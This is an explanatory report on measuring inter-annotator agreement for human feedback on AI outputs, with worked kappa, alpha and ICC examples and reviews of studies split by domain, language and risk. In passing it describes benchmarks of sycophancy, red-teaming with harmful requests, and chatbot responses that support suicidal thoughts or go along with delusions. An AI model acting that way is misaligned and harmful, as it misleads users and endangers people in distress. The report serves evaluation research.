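# Inter-annotator agreement by domain, language and risk: measuring and controlling the quality of human feedback on AI outputs

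## What is feedback annotation, and what does an agreement figure measure?

Feedback annotation means comparing, rating or grading the outputs of AI systems so that developers can use the results to train and test models. The people who do this, called annotators, include crowd workers, contractors with weeks of training, physicians and lawyers. Two annotators can judge the same output differently, so developers give some items to several annotators and count how often their labels match. They usually publish the result as a single number, the inter-annotator agreement. This number measures only how consistently annotators label the same items, though readers tend to take it as a measure of how good the labels are.

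### What the annotator sees, and where the labels go

An item is one thing to label, such as a prompt with two responses. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. The annotator sees the question, two responses side by side, and guidelines on what makes a response better. Response A says in one line that it is safe for most adults. Response B gives the same answer, adds that people with a stomach ulcer should avoid ibuprofen, and lists a daily limit for each drug.

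If the annotator has to choose between responses A and B, the label is a pairwise preference. It doesn't show whether either response is good, because the annotator has to choose one even if both contain a dangerous dose. Other projects ask for a score on a rating scale. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), three people scored a university chatbot's answers about exam deferrals from 0 to 2, once for groundedness (whether the chatbot's policy documents support the answer) and once for correctness. A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria that a response either meets or fails, for example "warns people with a stomach ulcer against ibuprofen". Response B meets that criterion and response A fails it, and the annotator can mark this without deciding which response is better overall.

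Pairwise preferences mostly go into a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score outputs and then use to train another model. In the usual set-up the reward model gives each response a number, r, and developers adjust the model until the gap between the two numbers predicts the annotators' choices:

probability that an annotator prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance and a gap of 2 to about 88%. If annotators split evenly between short medical answers and cautious ones, the gap shrinks towards zero and the model in training gets hardly any signal either way. If they consistently lean towards the wrong answer, the model gets a strong signal to produce it.

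Met-or-not-met labels suit a safety classifier, a model that flags prompts or responses that break a policy. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring method, use human labels as an answer key or to check an automatic grader. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) used them to check the grader in a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to side with its user even when the user is wrong. The grader was a model judge, a language model that graded the free-form responses. Four annotators sorted 48 of these responses into three classes without seeing the judge's verdicts. On the 38 complete responses, pairs of annotators agreed 77.6% of the time on average. The judge matched the annotators' majority label on 82.9% of the 35 responses that had one. It differed from the majority on only six responses, but in nearly all of them it marked as incorrect what the annotators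 had called correct.

### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

The 77.6% figure is observed agreement, which is the share of annotator pairs that give an item the same label, averaged over the items. With two annotators, this is the share of items they label alike. For example, if both compare the same 100 response pairs, observed agreement is the number of response pairs they label alike divided by 100.

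| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Annotator 1 chooses B | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so the observed agreement is 0.75.

Some of those matches would have turned up even if neither person had read the responses. Two people who pick at random between two labels agree half of the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time, as Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out. A task with fewer labels therefore has a higher raw percentage from the start. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes the chance part out:

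kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement comes from how often each annotator used each label. Annotator 1 chose A on 55% of the pairs and annotator 2 on 60%. If their choices were independent, both would choose A on 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the pairs and both would choose B on 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, so the expected agreement is 0.51. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.24 / 0.49, or about 0.49. The annotators agreed 24 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

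Correcting for chance can move a model from the highest agreement to the lowest. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, had two native speakers label the outputs of several models as correct, incorrect or hallucinated (invented by the model). On one task, they agreed most often on Qwen3-235B's outputs, at 94.0%, which the paper attributes to how easily native speakers spot a blatant invention. Yet Qwen3-235B had the lowest kappa of the six models, at 0.58, while GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.84 with 91.5% raw agreement. Solving the kappa formula for the agreement expected by chance gives about 0.86 for Qwen3-235B and 0.47 for GPT-4.1, so one label must have dominated the Qwen3-235B outputs, leaving little room for agreement above chance.

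Many researchers don't correct for chance agreement. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) and found no chance-corrected figure in 26 of them. He chose the papers for prominence and relevance, so the share may not hold for the whole field.

### More annotators, missing labels and graded scales

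Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to label every item. Large annotation projects rarely work this way, because they divide the items among a changing pool of workers. Fleiss' kappa covers three or more annotators, who may differ from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of labels. It counts agreement by pairs. If two annotators choose A and a third chooses B, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item contributes 1/3. To calculate expected agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels into one distribution, while Cohen's kappa uses a separate distribution for each annotator. The two coefficients can therefore differ slightly even with two annotators. In the example above, A makes up 115 of the 200 labels, so the expected agreement is 0.511 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.488, compared with 0.490 for Cohen's. Both are called "kappa", and Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator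 Agreement*, asks researchers to state which one they used.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. D_e, the expected disagreement, is the average distance between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. When the labels have no order, as with A and B, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. In the example, D_o is 0.25 and D_e is about 0.491, so alpha is also about 0.491. With two annotators and no missing labels, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because the two formulas estimate chance differently. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, treats them as equal in this case.

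Alpha has two practical advantages. It can be calculated when some labels are missing, using every item that has at least two. Researchers can also change the distance to suit the scale, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, worked through an example with four observers and twelve items in which 7 of the 48 values are missing. The same answers give an alpha of 0.743 if the values 1 to 5 are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as points on a scale with equal steps, where the distance is the squared difference. Alpha rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values. Farinas and colleagues found the same effect with their 0-to-2 correctness scores. Ordinal alpha was 0.687 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.519, because the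 three raters often split between 1 and 2, and Fleiss' kappa counts every split as a full disagreement.

For numerical ratings researchers can use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + annotator variance + residual variance)

Annotator variance arises when some people score everything higher than others do, and residual variance is whatever remains. Suppose the item variance is 2, the annotator variance 0.5 and the residual variance 1.5. The ICC for a single annotator's score is then 2/4, or 0.50. This version counts differences in annotators' strictness as error. If only the order and spacing of the items matter, the annotator variance drops out and the ICC becomes 2/3.5, about 0.57. If the project will use the mean of three annotators' scores, the annotator and residual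 variances are each divided by three and the ICC is 0.75. James lists six such forms. An ICC reported without its form is nearly impossible to interpret, since the same ratings can yield any of these three values.

### What counts as good agreement

Most papers on AI evaluation would call a kappa of 0.49 "moderate". The label comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, by the biostatisticians Landis and Koch (1977). They labelled kappa values below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one medical example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had each sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients into four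 classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

Other writers use different labels or cut-offs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text on the University of York's website, compares the Landis and Koch scale with a version by Altman that replaces "slight" with "poor" and "substantial" with "good", and adds that what counts as good depends on how the assessment will be used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong, so the annotators in the worked example would fall short of acceptable. According to Artstein, computational linguists mostly settled on 0.8, with some tolerance for lower values. Caban denies that the Landis and Koch scale has any special authority in AI evaluation and asks for an alpha of at least 0.67 in exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80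 where the score is used to decide on deployment. Tying the threshold to the consequences of an error makes sense, but the 0.70 and the 0.80 are his own proposals. All of these cut-offs are conventions, and none of them can be used to work out how many labels are wrong.

### Agreement and correctness

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which means that the labelling process gives consistent results when different people carry it out. Validity means that the labels capture what they are supposed to capture. Artstein treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. If annotators contradict each other on a question of fact, some of them must be wrong or the label scheme does not suit the material. But annotators who agree may all be wrong, like two witnesses who share a prejudice, in Artstein and Poesio's comparison. Suppose the daily limit in response B is too high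 and both annotators, reassured by the detail, choose B. They agree perfectly on that item, and the reward model learns to favour the wrong dose.

*NepPlural* (2026) documents a shared mistake of this kind among three language models used as annotators to label personas in Nepali comments about migration. When the models had to choose a persona for every comment, they agreed with each other but assigned personas where people saw none, an error that checking only their agreement would have missed. Their majority label scored 0.50 against the human reference labels on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and weighs all label classes equally. On the comments where both human reference annotators had chosen a persona, the models' labels scored between 0.83 and 0.88, so the models chose personas well where one applied, and their error was assigning too many. When the models were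 allowed to abstain, the majority label's score rose to 0.74.

An earlier experiment measured both agreement and correctness. In *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds. Exploring Model Label Variation*, Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023) had four models, weak by present standards, sort English reviews into negative, neutral and positive. Fleiss' kappa between the models was 0.705, "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, but their majority label reached a macro-F1 of only 0.503, against 0.334 for random choice. Human annotators can also agree on wrong labels when they all follow guidelines that contain an error, or when none of them knows the subject. The items themselves can also be flawed. Caban describes a panel that scores an AI agent's conversations with a simulated user. If the simulation misrepresents how real people speak, the panel can agree perfectly about conversations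 that real users would never have.

### Slices

An agreement figure also depends on which items it covers. A slice is a subset of items that share a property the project can establish without looking at the labels. Artstein advises researchers to report agreement for each homogeneous part of the data as well as for the whole, because a high overall figure can hide a part on which annotators hardly agree. In 1977, Landis and Koch asked whether the two neurologists agreed equally well on both groups of patients. Their counts give a kappa of about 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for those from New Orleans.

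The three properties of an item that matter most in this report are its domain, language and risk. Domain is the item's subject, such as medicine, law, programming or everyday conversation, and it determines what an annotator must know to label the item well. Language means the language of the prompt and the responses. Risk is the harm that could follow if a bad output passed as a good one. Every item has all three properties, so the ibuprofen question, asked in Nepali, belongs to a medical slice, a Nepali slice and, because a wrong dose can injure someone, a high-risk slice. The agreement figure for each slice covers a different set of items and often a different group of annotators.

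## Why can one overall figure mislead?

Observed agreement over a whole collection is the average of each slice's agreement, weighted by the number of items in the slice that two or more annotators label. A slice with few such items has little effect on the overall figure, however much harm a wrong label in it could do.

### Small slices

Suppose two annotators label the same 2,000 items and agree on 90% of the 1,900 general items and 60% of the 100 high-risk items. They agree on 1,710 + 60 = 1,770 items in total, so the overall figure is 88.5%. The high-risk items make up 5% of the set but account for 40 of the 230 disagreements, about 17%.

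Suppose agreement on the high-risk items falls to 50%, the level two annotators would reach by tossing a coin to choose between two labels. The overall figure drops to 88.0%. With 2,000 items, its 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the drop can't be distinguished from noise. If the annotators also match on ten more general items, the overall figure doesn't change. The high-risk figure has a margin of error of about 10 points on 100 items, so the project couldn't yet be sure that agreement had fallen, but it would have a reason to double-label more high-risk items to find out.

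A different mix of items can reverse a comparison between two teams. Suppose a second team also labels 2,000 items, half of them high-risk, and agrees on 92% of the general items and 65% of the high-risk ones. It beats the first team on both types of item, but its overall figure is 78.5%, ten points lower than the first team's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Silver (2026) recounts in *Beyond Popular Science* that Udny Yule and Karl Pearson documented early cases, and that Edward Simpson showed in a 1951 paper that a comparison can go one way in each of two groups and the other way in their combined totals.

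### Slices with different label rates

When a project pools its slices, overall observed agreement stays between the lowest and highest slice figures, but overall kappa can fall outside the range of the slice kappas because pooling changes the expected agreement. Suppose two annotators label 200 questions about weapons and 200 about cooking as harmful or safe. Each calls 90% of the weapons items and 10% of the cooking items harmful, and within each slice their labels are statistically independent. They both choose "harmful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the weapons items (162 items) and both choose "safe" on 1% (2 items).

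| | Both harmful | Both safe | Split | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 162 | 2 | 36 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Cooking | 2 | 162 | 36 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Pooled | 164 | 164 | 72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Within both the weapons slice and the cooking slice, the annotators agree on which questions are harmful exactly as often as chance predicts. But in the pooled table each annotator has called half of the 400 items harmful, so the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which is "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

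The 0.64 comes entirely from the fact that both annotators can see which slice an item is in. For two labels, the arithmetic is simple:

pooled expected disagreement = average expected disagreement within slices + 2 × covariance of the annotators' "harmful" rates across slices

The covariance measures whether the two annotators' rates rise and fall together. Here each rate is 0.4 above the mean of 0.5 in one slice and 0.4 below it in the other, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Pooling raises the expected disagreement from 0.18 to 0.18 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.50, while the observed disagreement stays at 0.18, so kappa rises from 0 to 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64. The inflation shrinks quickly when the slices are less extreme. With "harmful" rates of 70% and 30%, the same guesswork gives a pooled kappa of only 0.16. If one annotator's rate rises from one slice to the other while the other annotator's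 falls, the covariance is negative and pooling lowers kappa.

The pooled kappa correctly describes agreement over the mixed collection, but it partly reflects annotators' ability to tell weapons from cooking. The project team knew which slice each item belonged to before it hired anyone, and it pays annotators to find the harmful items within a slice. A safety classifier trained on these labels could learn to flag weapons as a topic but would learn nothing reliable about which questions about weapons are dangerous.

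Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, modelled a rater who classifies the same items twice, labelling some systematically and guessing on the unclear ones. The items come from two populations, one with the feature the rater is looking for and one without it. When guessing, the rater answers "positive" 90% of the time in the first population and 10% of the time in the second. Kappa then overestimates the share of items that the rater labels systematically, whatever the mix of the two populations. With her numbers and an equal mix, that share is 35%, but kappa is about 0.77.

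In *Estimating Inter-Rater Reliability Using Pooled Data Induces Paradoxical Confounding*, Yarnold (2015) compared the reliability of pooled ratings with that of separate pairs of raters, using data from the Emergency Severity Index, which hospitals use to sort emergency patients by urgency. He found that pooling distorted the results, attributed the distortion to Simpson's paradox, and suspects that pooling has also inflated published reliability estimates for other instruments. Ratings on one triage scale can't establish a claim that broad, but the result matters for annotation projects with a changing pool of workers, because their pooled data mix pairs of annotators as well as slices. *Measurement of interrater agreement with adjustment for covariates* (1996) makes the similar but more cautious point that if the rate at which raters use a label depends on another variable, ignoring that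 variable may inflate the estimate of agreement.

One remedy is a stratified kappa, which averages the kappas calculated separately in each slice. Barlow, Lai and Azen (1991), in *A comparison of methods for calculating a stratified kappa*, compared three ways of weighting the slices: equally, by the number of items, and by the inverse of the variance, which gives more weight to slices with more precise estimates. In their simulations, weighting by the number of items was moderately efficient under most conditions. They also applied the methods to surgeons' and graders' judgments of retinal photographs, with patients grouped by the initial severity of their disease. In the weapons and cooking example, all three weightings give the correct answer of 0.

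Barlow and colleagues average kappa across slices on the assumption that agreement is the same in each, so the average estimates one common value. If kappa is 0.8 on general items and 0.2 on high-risk items, and general items make up 95% of the set, the average weighted by size is 0.77. Calculating kappa within each slice removes the credit annotators get just for knowing which slice an item is in, but the average can hide low agreement in a small slice as easily as before.

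### Which systems the annotators compare

With pairwise preferences, agreement also depends on how far apart the two responses are in quality. Suppose each annotator independently prefers response A with probability p, given by the reward-model formula. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when the two rewards are equal and 79% when A's reward is higher by 2 (p ≈ 0.88). The same two annotators following the same guidelines can therefore produce either figure, depending on which pairs they compare.

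Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured this effect on deep-research systems, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank reports from three systems at a time on computer-science questions. Two experts ranked each set of three, which took 45 to 50 minutes. The rankings for 200 questions gave 600 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then recalculated the experts' agreement with each other, and with scores from the benchmark's model judge, for smaller groups of systems. These groups contained either the best systems, which were close in quality, or systems far apart in the experts' final ranking.

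| Systems compared | Experts with each other | Model judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Two of most different quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |

Agreement among the experts is almost 18 points higher on the two most different systems than on the two best ones, though the experts and their instructions are the same. The choice of systems also affects whether the model judge appears worse or better than a second expert. The judge matches the experts about 12 points less often than they match each other on the two best systems, but about 11 points more often on the two most different ones.

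The exact size of the effect is uncertain. If the project sampled the six systems evenly, each pair accounts for only about 40 comparisons, so the two-system percentages have wide margins of error. Hwang and colleagues also picked the "different" systems from a ranking based on the same experts' preferences, which favours pairs on which those experts happened to agree. Still, the effect is in the direction the formula predicts, and the three-system figures fit that prediction too.

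The agreement figure also depends on how the researchers treated ties. They counted a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. They report that giving half credit in such cases would raise agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. That can't be right as described, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it to only 77.5%. But a stricter rule for ties does lower agreement, and they name it as one reason their figure is below those of similar benchmarks. Three of those benchmarks reported human agreement of 68% to 84%, each with only three or four systems. A reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the other projects had better annotators.

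Agreement can also differ between slices of one project because of the models being compared. If the English slice compares two strong models and the Nepali slice compares a strong model with a weak one, the Nepali annotators may agree more often simply because their choices are easier. If a developer improves a model and keeps comparing it with the same strong rival, agreement may fall as the two become harder to tell apart, even if the annotators work just as carefully.

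### Slices with no overlapping items

Agreement can only be measured on items that at least two annotators have labelled. Suppose the 2,000 items in the weighting example are all in English, but a tenth of the project's whole collection is in Nepali and each Nepali item has only one label. The 88.5% then gives no information about agreement on the Nepali items, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Agreement over the whole collection could therefore be anywhere from 79.7% to 89.7%. Narrowing these ranges would require a second label on at least some of the Nepali items.

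Such gaps are easy to overlook when a project describes its data in general terms. In *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024) found 110 papers on language technology that claimed to use a "typologically diverse" set of languages, meaning languages that differ widely in structure. Four of the papers didn't name their languages at all. The languages in the rest were skewed towards Europe, and no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. They also showed that a skewed selection of languages can make a model's multilingual performance look better than it is. They studied model performance, not agreement between annotators, but average agreement has the same weakness because it also depends on which languages are tested.

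A low overall figure can also be hard to interpret. In their own annotation, two of them recorded which languages each paper used and reached a kappa of 0.44. They attributed this partly to calculating agreement over all languages together, and partly to inconsistent codes, such as "jap" and "jpn" for Japanese. The 0.44 alone doesn't distinguish disagreements about a paper's content from different spellings of the same answer.

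The items in a slice that get more than one label may also not represent the slice. If items get a second label only when the first annotator marks them as harmful, harmful items will be far more common among the double-labelled items than in the whole slice. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, which compared two kinds of medical records, found that the sampling method changed how common the conditions were, which in turn changed kappa. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example with 60 eyes in which balancing the two labels raises kappa from 0.18 to 0.77 while observed agreement stays at 88%.

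### When one figure is enough

The overall figure is still the better estimate if the slices really are alike, because it rests on more items. Suppose the general and the high-risk annotators both agree 90% of the time. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points using the 100 high-risk items alone, but about 1.3 using all 2,000 items. Splitting the data into ever smaller slices would make each estimate less precise.

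The overall figure is also adequate, even when agreement differs between slices, if people will use the labels in the same mix as the overlap set and a disagreement matters equally wherever it occurs. In the weighting example, two annotators would agree on about 88.5% of items drawn at random from that mix, on average. If high-risk items make up 30% of the intended use, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%. Even when the mix matches, disagreements on high-risk items matter more almost by definition, so the second condition fails for them.

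To find out whether slices are alike, a project has to calculate their figures separately at least once and test the difference. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, developed such a test for AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. The test measures how poorly the data fit the assumption that every slice has the same coefficient. They recommend a common figure only if that assumption is reasonable, and their method allows label rates to differ between slices. This allowance is essential because the weapons and cooking slices have identical kappas, so a test of equal kappas would find no difference, but pooling the two tables would still give 0.64.

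When slices are small, a test that finds no difference is weak evidence that their agreement is the same. Honda and Ohyama simulated two slices of 20 items each with true coefficients of 0.1 and 0.5, a gap that would matter in almost any project. The test detected it in only 24% of the simulations when both labels were equally common. A project does better to decide first how large a difference it can tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points of observed agreement and both slices come out at 90%. With the 1,900 general items, the project needs about 150 high-risk items to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 5 points. With 20 high-risk items, the margin is about 13 points, so the project can't yet justify using the overall figure for the high-risk slice.

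## How much does agreement differ between domains, languages and levels of risk?

Several studies from 2026 report agreement separately by domain, language or kind of harm. The figures range from below chance to above 0.90, sometimes within one dataset. But in most of these studies the annotators also differ between categories, so a gap in agreement may come from the annotators as easily as from the subject or the language.

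### Domains

For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks in eleven domains. Although the talks are human speech, the students had to judge tone and implied meaning, as annotators of AI outputs often do. They first decided whether each sentence was evaluative, meaning it expressed a feeling or an opinion, and then sorted the evaluative ones into affect (feelings), judgement (of people's behaviour) and appreciation (of things). Each domain had two talks, and two students labelled each talk.

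When the students judged whether a sentence was evaluative, their Cohen's kappa was at least 0.51 in education, entertainment, politics and technology. It was much lower in history and psychology, and next lowest in medicine and business. The students agreed less on the three categories, where Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.04 to 0.54 depending on the domain and category. History and psychology again had the lowest agreement.

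A senior researcher with experience of the labelling scheme also labelled 40 sentences from each domain. When these labels were compared with the students', agreement (alpha) on whether a sentence was evaluative was moderate in technology, education, philosophy and science, slight in business and entertainment, and absent in psychology. Among the students alone, agreement in entertainment had been among the highest. If the researcher's labels are right, as Imamovic and colleagues assume, the students consistently made the same mistakes in entertainment.

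In psychology, the three annotators couldn't agree on which sentences were evaluative, but they reached an alpha of at least 0.83 on some categories. This is probably because category agreement covers only sentences that the annotators had already called evaluative. Few of the 40 sentences can have qualified in psychology, and those that did were probably the obvious ones.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the domains. If the chosen talks were of typical length, the students' figures are based on about 280 sentences per domain, which gives a kappa of 0.5 a margin of error of about 0.10, so a sharp drop is unlikely to be sampling noise. The researcher's comparison used 40 sentences, which gives a margin of about 0.27 for two annotators, so most of the differences in it could be noise. A bigger problem than sample size is that each student labelled only one domain. Imamovic and colleagues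 say that the results depended on which students labelled a text, and they blame fatigue, lack of interest and weak English as well as unfamiliar subjects. None of the students was a native English speaker. If the psychology students had labelled politics instead, politics might have come last. Separating the effect of the domain from that of the students would require the same people to label several domains.

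### Domain and language together

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) analyses human ratings from WMT25, the 2025 round of a machine-translation competition. Annotators marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. The data cover 14 language pairs and five domains (news, social media, literary texts, dialogue and education). Not every pair has every domain, so there are 44 combinations of language pair and domain.

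Alpha between the human annotators was nearly always below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff set for tentative conclusions. Agreement was very low throughout for translation from English to Maasai, a language with few digital resources. Agreement also varied substantially between domains within the same language pair, so reporting one figure per language, rather than one for the whole collection, would still hide much of the variation.

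English to Egyptian Arabic was the exception, with alpha above 0.90 in every domain. When Almaghout and colleagues read some of the translations, they found that most, by their estimate 60%, were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, rather than Egyptian. The guidelines told annotators to give a score of 0 to any translation in the wrong variety, and they did so consistently. A project that ranked its languages by agreement would have put this one first and perhaps stopped checking it.

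A simple calculation shows how much this can do to alpha. Suppose both annotators give 60% of the translations a 0. On the other 40% their scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and the two annotators' scores are completely unrelated, so they don't agree at all on which of these translations are better. With squared differences as the distance, the expected disagreement between two unrelated scores is twice their variance:

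D_o = 0.4 × (2 × 20²) = 320

D_e = 2 × (0.6 × 0.4 × 80² + 0.4 × 20²) = 2 × 1,696 = 3,392

alpha = 1 − 320 / 3,392 ≈ 0.91

The annotators in this example reach an alpha of 0.91 just by telling the two varieties of Arabic apart. The real annotators may well have agreed on the Egyptian translations too, but the published figure isn't enough to confirm it. That would require removing the translations in the wrong variety and recalculating alpha. The annotators were right to give those translations a 0 under the guidelines, but so many were in the wrong variety that only 40% of the items were left to measure what the project presumably wanted to know.

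Almaghout and colleagues also had professional annotators rate translations of web pages in 70 language pairs, mostly with 100 or 200 passages per pair and two independent ratings of each passage. Here the score was a weighted count of errors, with 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. Only a few pairs reached an alpha of 0.667, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. English to Hindi and English to Thai had alphas that were close to zero or negative.

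On average, the 32 language pairs without English had clearly lower agreement than the pairs with English. These 32 pairs connect only eight languages, all of which have plenty of text and speakers: German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The paper nevertheless describes most of these pairs as low-resource. People who can judge a translation from, say, Korean into Chinese may be scarce, and the paper names the annotators' expertise and training as a possible cause of the lower agreement.

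The disagreement in Hindi and Thai may also come from particular annotators. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of four models that rated the same translations, agreed much better with one round of human ratings than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues infer that something went wrong in one round. Only three people rated the Thai translations over both rounds, so one careless or badly briefed annotator could have caused most of the disagreement.

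### Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, found that agreement did not fall in the languages with fewer resources. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to expose unsafe behaviour. They gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and sampled 720 responses in each language, 120 per model. Two native speakers of the language independently judged whether each response was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the request.

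| | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: share of responses with disagreement | 4.4% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Harmful: kappa, lowest to highest model | 0.70–0.98 | 0.66–0.98 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Helpful: share with disagreement | 9.6% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| Helpful: kappa | 0.64–0.98 | 0.66–0.92 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Understood: share with disagreement | 5.6% | 3.1% | 8.1% |
| Understood: kappa | 0.66–0.91 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.67–0.89 |

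Yoruba has the fewest disagreements on all three questions. The study's two lowest kappas, 0.64 and 0.65, are for the helpfulness of English responses from GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B.

The Yoruba annotators may have agreed well because, as with Egyptian Arabic, the models' outputs were poor and so easier to judge. Qwen3-32B understood 99% of the English requests but only 8% of the Yoruba ones, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82% to 8%. Llama sometimes repeated the Yoruba request, and another model, Aya 101, produced the same greeting over and over. Two annotators are unlikely to disagree about whether repeated greetings are dangerous. If the models' Yoruba improves, the annotators will have to judge real answers, and their agreement could fall.

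A single disagreement can also change kappa substantially in this subset. The lowest Yoruba kappa for harmfulness, 0.66, is for Qwen3-32B, which gave a harmful response to about 1% of the requests, or roughly one of the 120 in the sample. Suppose one annotator marks a single response as harmful and the other marks that response and one more. They agree on 119 of 120 responses, but the agreement expected by chance is 97.5%, so kappa is (0.9917 − 0.9753) / (1 − 0.9753), or 0.66, the same as the published value. The published value therefore does not show that agreement was weaker than in English, where the same model had a kappa of 0.70 and harmful responses were more common.

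Anyanwu and colleagues required a kappa of at least 0.60 and don't say what they would have done with a lower one, so the absence of lower values is weak evidence about how hard the task was. They also report a kappa of 1.00 in every language for whether the model had refused. But a keyword search had flagged the likely refusals before people confirmed them, so the annotators started from the same suggestion.

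Two other comparisons between languages are harder to interpret. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports similar kappas for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi (0.65 to 0.69), but these measure agreement between a model judge and human annotators, not between people. In 2024, the developers of Aya 101 collected repeated human preferences between two responses. They tested five combinations of a language and a pair of models, with about 100 prompts each, and the repeated ratings matched 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the combination. The margins of error are about 10 points at the bottom of that range and 8 at the top, so the two extremes probably differ. But both the language and the models varied between combinations, so either could explain the gap.

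Raw agreement is also harder to compare between languages when raters call ties at different rates. When raters compared Aya with a version trained to refuse harmful requests, they called 36% of the pairs a tie on average, but 59% in Hindi. If the other votes split evenly, two raters voting at random would agree 43% of the time at the Hindi rates and about a third of the time at the average rates. The same raw agreement would therefore be weaker evidence in Hindi that raters share a judgment.

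### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Experts may disagree most where a wrong label does the most damage. The fullest evidence comes from Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*. They wrote 90 messages like those people in distress might send to a chatbot, covering ten kinds of risk, such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with delusions. The messages varied in clinical severity (low, moderate or high) and in how directly the writer described the problem. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, producing 360 responses.

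Three certified psychiatrists rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors without knowing which model had written it. They used a rubric that described each score, and had spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their disagreements. The table gives the form of intraclass correlation that counts differences in strictness as error, first for a single psychiatrist's score and then for the mean of all three.

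| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
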